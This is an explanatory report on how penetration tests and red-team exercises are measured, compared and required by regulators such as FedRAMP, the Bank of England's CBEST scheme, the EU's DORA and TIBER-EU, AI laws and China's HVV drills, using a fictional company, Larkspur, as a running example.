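A test's results can depend more on the testers' skill than on the state of the product. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's experiment, the weakest model found an average of 11.5 security flaws per run, while the best found 121 in the same code. The ten human professionals who competed with ARTEMIS also varied, finding between 3 and 13 flaws each.

Results also depend on the instructions and budget. GLM-5.1 found an average of 30.5 flaws per run with a minimal prompt and 71.5 with fuller instructions that listed types of vulnerability and explained how to avoid false alarms. The cost of a run also rose from about $13 to $71, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra work the model did. However, spending alone is not a reliable measure of quality. GLM-5.3-Flash found more flaws than GPT-5.5, at about 5 cents per flaw compared with $1.25.

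Whether testers find a particular flaw can depend on what they know beforehand. When Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints, it found one database flaw only with the most detailed hints.

Some variation is chance. The ten scans of Pillow used the same scanner on the same code, but reported between 125 and 147 findings each. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) suggests that some findings vary more than others. When AI models found a flaw that Snyk's scanner had also reported, they found it in all five repeated runs 85% of the time. Only 14% of their other reports appeared in all five. The reference was Snyk's scanner, which the company sells, so those other reports could include real flaws that the scanner missed as well as false alarms.

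For a reader to compare two tests, each report should state:

- the version of the product, and which parts the testers could and couldn't attack
- the accounts, documents and hints they started with
- who or what did the testing, including any AI model and its instructions, and how many hours and how much money they used
- which defences were active, and whether the defenders knew about the test
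- what counted as one flaw, one attempt and one success, and who decided
- every attack they tried, with the number of attempts and successes
- what they didn't have time to examine

Severity ratings also need an explanation. Galea Curmi and Wilde let the models rate the flaws, and the software's maintainers usually thought the ratings were too high. A company that switches from human testers to an agent could report far more "critical" flaws without any change in its security.

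At Larkspur, last year's testers had ten days and the source code, while this year's had five days and no code, so the board can conclude almost nothing from the fall from 14 flaws to 8. For a fair comparison, Larkspur could set up last year's version in a staging account and have one team attack both versions under the same conditions. Half the team should start with the old version and half with the new one, because people will work faster on the second version they see. If they find 13 flaws in the old version and 5 in the new one, security has probably improved.

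An AI agent makes the test cheap enough to repeat several times. Larkspur should include some attacks that its engineers haven't seen, because the engineers may have blocked last year's attacks one by one without correcting the underlying mistakes.

### Do companies that test more suffer fewer breaches?

Larkspur wants to know whether testing makes a costly breach less likely, and all these measures are only proxies for that. No strong study shows that companies that run more penetration tests or red-team exercises have fewer or cheaper breaches. There is some evidence about other precautions, but it has serious problems.

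Comparing companies that test with companies that don't could easily give the wrong answer, because companies often improve their security after an attack. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) matched 102 American firms that suffered ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 similar firms that had not reported one. In 2018 both groups had security products covering about 1.5 of five basic functions, such as detecting attacks and recovering from them. By 2022 the attacked firms covered 2.4 and the others 1.9. Someone who looked only at the 2022 figures might conclude that having more security products makes a ransomware attack more likely.

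In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues analysed a survey of 993 Israeli firms and found that those with more precautions had more incidents. Because firms may adopt precautions after an attack, they then used whether a firm had fully implemented a 2017 government security directive to separate those precautions from earlier ones. After this correction, more precautions were linked to fewer incidents. For the firms most at risk, adopting six basic precautions, including two-factor authentication and prompt updates, cut the estimated chance of an incident from 80% to 42%.

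That is better evidence than a simple comparison, but it is sound only if the directive reduced incidents solely by leading firms to adopt more precautions. A firm that works through more than 140 pages of government guidance may be more careful in other ways too. The survey also counted both successful attacks and attempted ones that a firm had to deal with. Gandal and colleagues draw no conclusions about individual precautions, so their result can't show whether penetration testing works.

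*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies, ranked reducing the number of exposed systems as the top precaution and installing updates quickly as the second. Penetration testing wasn't among the precautions it discussed. Researchers tend to study what they can measure from outside a company, and they can't see its test reports, so the omission doesn't mean that testing is useless. A good penetration test helps with both of the top precautions by showing which exposed systems and missing updates matter most. But if a company hasn't yet done this basic work, a cheap scan can find much of what it needs to fix.

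The nearest evidence on outside checking comes from accounting, where auditors of public companies have to test the controls on computer systems that affect the financial statements. *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches* (Liu, 2023) found that data breaches became less likely when auditing improved for reasons probably unrelated to the company's own security. This makes it more plausible that outside testers can help too, although checking controls is different work from trying to break in.

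Insurers have better data on actual losses. Marsh McLennan, a large insurance broker, reported in 2025 that organisations that regularly run tabletop exercises and breach-response drills were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event. If the chance was 10% a year without the exercises, it would be 8.7% with them. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* describes the broker's method, which matches insurance claims with questionnaires that companies fill in about themselves. Companies know that good answers can help them get insurance, and those that hold regular drills are probably better managed. The drills also test how people respond, so the figure is weak evidence of the value of finding technical flaws.

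Surveys of breach costs have a different weakness. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* put the average cost at $4.99 million. A summary by the software-security company Cycode lists offensive security testing among the factors that IBM most strongly associated with lower costs. The largest saving, $253,805 or about 5% of the average cost, was associated with building security checks into software development, so the saving associated with testing must have been smaller.

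IBM's sample consisted of just over 600 companies that had all suffered a breach, according to IT Brew's *AI powers a 12% YOY increase in data breach costs*. Any company that testing had helped to avoid a breach wasn't in the survey, so IBM's figures can't show whether testing prevents breaches. The companies that test may also have had lower costs for other reasons. IBM has a commercial interest in the findings because its X-Force division has a team that simulates attacks.

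The same caution applies to a survey of 450 security leaders by Pentera, which sells automated penetration testing. TechRadar's *Security breaches are causing more damage than ever before* reports that 93% of breached enterprises suffered consequences such as downtime or financial loss, and that enterprises spend 13% of their security budgets on penetration testing. The article attributes some of the damage to inadequate testing, but neither figure compares companies that test more with those that test less.

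Most of the field lacks good data. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* argues that governments can't currently tell whether cybersecurity is improving, and that this makes it hard to rank security practices by how well they work.

An insurer could provide much better evidence on whether penetration tests prevent breaches by offering free tests to a random half of its customers and comparing the two halves' claims. The trial would have to be large because breaches are rare. If 2% of untested companies made a claim each year and testing cut this to 1%, the insurer would need about 2,300 companies in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The tests would cost about $46 million at $20,000 each, or about $700,000 if AI agents brought the price down to $300. The insurer would also have to record which companies fixed the problems the testers found, because a test is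 unlikely to prevent a breach if nobody acts on the report.

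## What regulators and customers require

Larkspur's board can ask the testers what they attacked and how long they spent on it, but Larkspur's customers usually can't. Suppose a bank wants to offer the invoicing software to its small-business clients and asks for evidence that the software is secure. Larkspur could send a certificate, a summary letter from its testers or their full report. The bank's supervisor may also require the bank to let outsiders attack its live systems, and that exercise can extend to suppliers such as Larkspur.

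### What an outsider receives

| Evidence | Who does the testing | Scope | Frequency | What the outsider sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | An accredited auditor, who may not attack anything | The parts of the company named on the certificate | Usually a check every year | The standard, the scope and the dates |
| Summary letter | A firm that the company hired | Whatever the company and the firm agreed | Usually once a year | The dates, the scope and perhaps the number of open findings |
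| Full report | The same firm | The same | The same | Every finding, with evidence |
| Supervised exercise | Usually outside testers, whom the authority can reject | Business functions that the authority approves | About every three years | The supervisor sees the results and the repair plan, but customers normally see neither |

ISO 27001 is the main international standard for managing information security. To certify Larkspur, an auditor examines how it handles risks, access and incidents, but nobody has to try to break into its systems.

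A summary letter at least comes from people who attacked the product, but Larkspur pays them, agrees the scope with them and decides which test the letter describes. If a broad test in March produced five serious findings and a narrow one in September produced none, Larkspur could mislead the bank with an accurate letter about the September test.

The full report removes much of that doubt, but it would also help an intruder, particularly while some findings remain open. Companies therefore often show it only under a confidentiality agreement. If the bank can't get the report, it should ask for a letter that gives the scope, the number of days, the testers' starting access and the number of serious findings still open, all of which would be of little use to an intruder.

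### FedRAMP's rules for cloud services

If Larkspur wanted to sell to the US government, it would probably need approval from FedRAMP. Synack, which sells penetration tests, says that agencies can reuse a FedRAMP approval instead of each assessing every provider. FedRAMP replaced many of its rules in June 2026, when it released the Consolidated Rules for 2026 (FedRAMP, *Propelling Change*, 2026).

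FedRAMP now calls its approval a "certification". According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), the new word should stop people confusing it with a federal agency's separate permission to operate. Of the four certification classes, Class A is for services that plan to reach a higher class later, and Classes B, C and D replace the old Low, Moderate and High levels.

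The older of FedRAMP's two types of certification, Rev5, uses NIST's catalogue of security controls. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) sets out what an independent assessor must examine every year for Rev5. The list includes penetration testing in Class B, and both penetration testing by an independent team and red-team exercises in Classes C and D.

Each year, the assessor checks the control by confirming that the provider does the testing it has committed to, but FedRAMP's current wording lets the provider decide how often to run a penetration test and on which systems. That wording requires independent testers only for the penetration test. Under the earlier rules, a provider could run its own red-team exercise if its outside assessor attested to it, according to Schellman's *Recommendations for Self-Managed FedRAMP Red Team Exercises* (2024).

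The current wording doesn't name any particular attack either, whereas the 2022 guidance required testers to try to cross from one tenant to another. An agency worried about flaws like the one in Entra ID should ask the provider whether it still runs that test, on which systems and how often.

The new rules are stricter about evidence and require a provider to show both that a protection exists and that it works. Larkspur could show assessors the setting that stops its build service from reading customer data, but it would also need proof that the cloud blocks the service when it tries. FedRAMP tells assessors to examine the protection itself, including the code where appropriate, and not to rely on documents or screenshots.

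The assessor then summarises the results for each requirement and for the whole service, including any failures and disagreements. The provider puts these summaries in the package that agencies read. It may change their layout but not their meaning, and the assessor has to check that the meaning is unchanged. FedRAMP no longer requires a separate assessment report, so an agency that wants the details of a penetration test may have to ask for them.

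Assessors may also advise the providers they assess, as long as the advice doesn't compromise their objectivity. FedRAMP expects them to keep enough distance to challenge a provider's claims. Allowing advice is sensible, because an assessor who notices a better way to test something should say so. But the provider chooses and pays the assessor, and an agency can't easily see whether the assessor has softened a finding after a friendly conversation.

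The newer type of certification, 20x, relies more on automated evidence. At least once a year, an independent assessor examines Key Security Indicators, the security results a provider has to demonstrate. Synack describes penetration testing under 20x as one source of evidence for continuous vulnerability detection, rather than a separate annual requirement. That suits a service that changes every day, but a buyer can't assume from a 20x certificate that a human tester recently attacked the service.

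Many providers haven't switched to the new rules yet. Existing Rev5 services generally have to adopt them at their first independent assessment completed after January 1, 2027. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027. It expects existing Rev5 certifications to end by 2029 but hasn't set a final date.

### CBEST and its latest findings

British financial regulators run a testing scheme called CBEST, in addition to checking companies' own tests. The Bank of England runs it with the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, and it tests the live systems of important banks, insurers, asset managers and market operators. One firm works out which real attackers would plausibly target the company, and testers then imitate their methods. In 2024 the regulators added a related scheme, STAR-FS, for a wider range of companies.

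Each company's results stay confidential, but the regulators publish the common weaknesses every year. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) draws on 13 assessments. The testers exploited familiar weaknesses:

- computers that lacked updates or had inconsistent settings
- weak passwords, and passwords in spreadsheets and open file shares
- administrator and service accounts with too many permissions
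- monitoring tools so poorly tuned that they missed the early stages of an attack
- networks with little separation between critical systems, or between development and live systems
- helpdesks that did little or nothing to check who was calling

CISA's red team found several of the same problems in American organisations. Large financial companies have far more money for security than most of those organisations, so a lack of money probably doesn't fully explain the problems. The Bank of England suggests that companies often fix the specific fault but not its cause. If a tester finds a password in a spreadsheet, for example, the company may delete the spreadsheet without giving staff a better place to keep passwords.

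The Bank also counted 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per assessment. This was the first year it matched the attacks to the ATT&CK catalogue, so there is no earlier figure to show whether British finance is becoming easier or harder to attack. The Bank also doesn't say how many attempts failed.

The companies also rated their own ability to collect and use information about attackers. On average, they rated themselves above their targets in all four areas, and lowest at planning what information they needed. Such self-ratings are weak evidence, and the Bank advises companies to compare themselves with others in the industry.

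Attacks through suppliers were among the most common scenarios, along with social engineering and malicious insiders. Britain is setting up a separate regime for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2026) expected the first suppliers to come under it later that year.

CBEST is also designed to keep testers and companies from becoming too comfortable with each other. Testing firms need accreditation from CREST, an industry body. The regulators strongly encourage companies to choose a different firm each time, one with no earlier conclusions of its own to protect, and will question companies that don't.

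### One European test from notice to closure

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 17, 2025. It requires selected financial companies, which may include large banks, to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years, although the authorities can change the interval. Despite the name, this testing is closer to a red-team exercise, because the testers pursue goals in secret.

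DORA sets out what a test must achieve, and the TIBER-EU framework, which the European Central Bank (ECB) first published in 2018, explains how to run one. The ECB revised the framework in early 2025 to match DORA (ECB, *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA*, 2025). In November 2025 it added a guide for the largest banks, which it supervises directly.

Suppose the ECB selects a large bank for a red-team test, one that processes payments for half a country. The ECB writes to one contact at the bank, who tells almost nobody else. The bank forms a control team and gives the test a code name, so that nobody can identify the bank from a misdirected email about its weaknesses. The ECB appoints a test manager, who approves the main steps but doesn't run the test.

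The bank has up to six months to prepare. It lists the functions it can't do without, such as payments, and the systems that support them. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes ten functions as a reasonable maximum. For each system, the control team sets at least one flag, a goal for the testers such as changing the amount of a planted payment. The bank's board should approve the scope.

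The bank also hires two outside teams in this period, one for threat intelligence and one for the attack. The ECB requires the largest banks to use outside testers. Other companies can use their own staff in exceptional cases, with the test manager's approval, but not after two internal tests in a row. Internal testers already know what the company's alarms detect, so they may avoid those alarms in ways an outside attacker couldn't.

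The intelligence team then spends four to six weeks studying the bank as an attacker would. It looks for leaked passwords, web addresses that resemble the bank's, vulnerable software and revealing posts by employees. It also identifies the groups most likely to attack the bank and proposes scenarios based on their methods. The control team chooses at least three scenarios, which together must threaten the availability of a service, the integrity of data and the confidentiality of information. For example, one group might shut down payments, another might alter them, and a third might steal customers' records. One scenario may use an attack that nobody has seen yet.

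The testers write a detailed plan in two or three weeks, then attack the live systems for at least 12 weeks. They meet the control team and the test manager at least once a week. If the testers can't get in, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a working account, so that they can still test the rest of the bank's defences. The control team must not give them the flag they are trying to reach or switch off a defence, and it must record any help it gives.

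If the defenders uncover the test before it ends, the control team proposes a way to continue in secret, which needs the test manager's approval. As a last resort, the remaining weeks can become a purple-team exercise. If the testers find a flaw too dangerous to leave, the bank can repair it at once.

When the attack is over, the control team tells the defenders that it was a test. The testers have four weeks to write their report. The defenders write their own, matching the testers' steps to what the defenders detected and the supporting log entries. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the two sides must also go through it together step by step and hold a purple-team exercise on anything they couldn't test.

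After the test manager has checked both reports, the bank has eight weeks to finish a summary and a repair plan. The plan must give the cause of each weakness, the person responsible for fixing it, the expected completion date and the risk of not fixing the weakness. If every stage takes the time described here, the test lasts about 15 months, not counting the test manager's checks.

Finally, the ECB issues an attestation. It gives the test dates, the functions in scope, any that went untested and whether the testers met the required standards, but it doesn't describe the weaknesses found. It confirms to customers that the bank ran a proper test, not that the bank's security is good. Its main use is to let other authorities accept the test, so that a bank with branches in five countries doesn't need a separate test in each.

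### When many banks share one cloud

If the payment system runs on a cloud that 20 other banks also use, the bank, like Larkspur, can authorise attacks only on its own part of that cloud.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) tells the bank to consider including the provider's systems, procedures and staff in the test if the bank's important functions depend on them. How far the provider takes part depends on the service and the contract. One of its employees might join the control team, while the colleagues who watch for intruders are not told about the test and count as defenders. The bank should make sure its contracts allow this testing well before the ECB's letter arrives, because a provider has little reason to agree to new terms in a hurry.

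A pooled test, in which several financial companies test a shared provider together, can go further. TIBER-EU sets several conditions for tests that involve more than one organisation:

- One control team leads, and everybody uses the same intelligence firm and the same testers.
- Each company assesses its own risks, and they assess the shared ones together.
- If an outside technology provider takes part, at least one scenario must cover its systems.

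The ECB will consider a pooled test of its largest banks only in exceptional cases, and only if a bank proposes it and the provider is willing. This caution is reasonable because a mistake could interrupt payments at 21 banks at once, and every additional participant makes the test harder to coordinate and keep secret. But without a pooled test, each bank may test its own accounts while none tests the control plane they all depend on, whose failure would do the most damage. Supervisors would then have to rely on the provider's own tests of the control plane.

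### What the rules require of AI developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and to protect the models and the computers that hold them. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025.

The code covers both AI red teaming and the security of the developer's own systems. A developer should have both its own staff and qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless the model is as safe as one that has already gone through the process or the developer has searched properly and found no suitable evaluators. For the developer's systems, the code lists independent security reviews and frequent red-team exercises against networks and buildings. A developer can replace these with other measures that achieve the same objective.

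The developer also has to state which attackers its security should stop, including insiders and intruders who don't work for a state. This resembles RAND's security levels, but the code doesn't require developers to reach a particular level. Developers send their full reports to the EU's AI Office and often need to publish at most a summary, so Larkspur would probably learn little about how well its supplier did.

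American states have so far relied mainly on published plans:

| Law | In force | Published safety framework | Outside audit | Penetration test or red-team exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Required | Not required | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Required | Every year from 2028 | No specific test, as far as the published summaries show |

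California's law makes large developers describe how they protect unreleased model weights and how they use outside evaluators. It also makes them follow the framework they publish, so a developer that promises an annual penetration test must carry one out. This gives cautious developers a reason to promise less. New York's law similarly requires frameworks and reports of serious incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

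*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. An auditor could do much of this audit by comparing the developer's records with its framework. That comparison would show whether the developer held the red-team exercise it promised, but it might not show whether a competent attacker could steal the model's weights.

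### China's national drills

Since 2016, China's Ministry of Public Security has run national drills known as HVV, from the Chinese for "protect the network". For a set period, teams of attackers try to break into the live systems of government bodies, state-owned companies and other important organisations. The organisers score both the attackers and the defenders.

Private companies supply much of the labour. Security firms provide attackers for some teams and defenders for others. Large technology companies such as Alibaba and Tencent protect their own systems and also sell cloud security services to organisations that take part. An organisation may therefore rely on one company for both its cloud and much of its defence during the drill.

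The ministry publishes very little about the results, so outsiders can't tell whether the defenders have improved. A scored drill may also encourage organisations to keep attackers out by switching off exposed systems until the drill ends, then switching them back on with the same weaknesses.

Chinese disclosure rules also differ from European ones. Since September 2021, makers of network products have had to report vulnerabilities in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. If a red team finds a flaw in a widely used product, the government may therefore know about it well before customers have a fix.

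### Do mandatory tests reward passing over learning?

Critics of compulsory testing argue that companies learn to satisfy the examiner. A company that has to be tested can choose an easy scope, hire lenient testers and put the certificate on its website.

FedRAMP came to a similar conclusion about its own rules, which used to set exact values for many controls, such as how often a provider had to do something. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) says that almost no providers tried to exceed these minimums. If FedRAMP required an action every 30 days, providers committed to 30 days, even if their commercial service did it daily.

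FedRAMP responded by removing most of the values and having providers state what they do. Providers could now describe their practices more honestly, and one that tests every month can get credit for it. But a provider can also commit to very little, so the change will work only if agencies read the commitments and reject weak ones. Agencies used to rely on FedRAMP for much of that judgement.

The ECB says that a TIBER-EU test doesn't end in "pass or fail" and describes the tests as "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments". If a bank blocks the testers at the first barrier, the test can continue because the control team can let them through to try the next one. A bank can still receive its attestation if the testers capture every flag, but it risks losing the attestation if it breaks the rules, for example by warning its defenders.

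The ECB has argued for some time that this approach needs more than the law provides. The law firm A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank Publishes Paper on TIBER EU* (2024) says TIBER-EU focuses heavily on what companies can learn from the tests.

The reply is convincing about the 12 weeks of attack, but less so about what comes before and after. The ECB also wants the test to serve as "an effective supervisory tool", and the team that supervises the bank assesses the results and the repair plan. TIBER-EU strongly encourages authorities to keep the people who manage a test out of the bank's supervision, which should make the bank more candid with them. But the bank's managers know that their supervisor will read the summary, so they have a reason to leave their oldest and weakest system out of the scope, and the test manager may not know enough about the bank to notice.

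Even with a good repair plan, a bank can be slow to fix the problems a test finds. The supervisor can follow up, but the next compulsory test may be three years away. FedRAMP has better follow-up for Rev5 services, because any control that fails one annual assessment must be included in the next. The Bank of England also advises companies to check, after installing a repair, that it has reduced the risk.

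A European supervisor could borrow that idea without turning the test into an exam. Six months after the repair plan, the same testers could spend a week trying to reach the flags they captured the first time, starting with the same access. The bank would have little to gain from a narrow scope or a polished summary, because only fixing the weaknesses would satisfy the supervisor.
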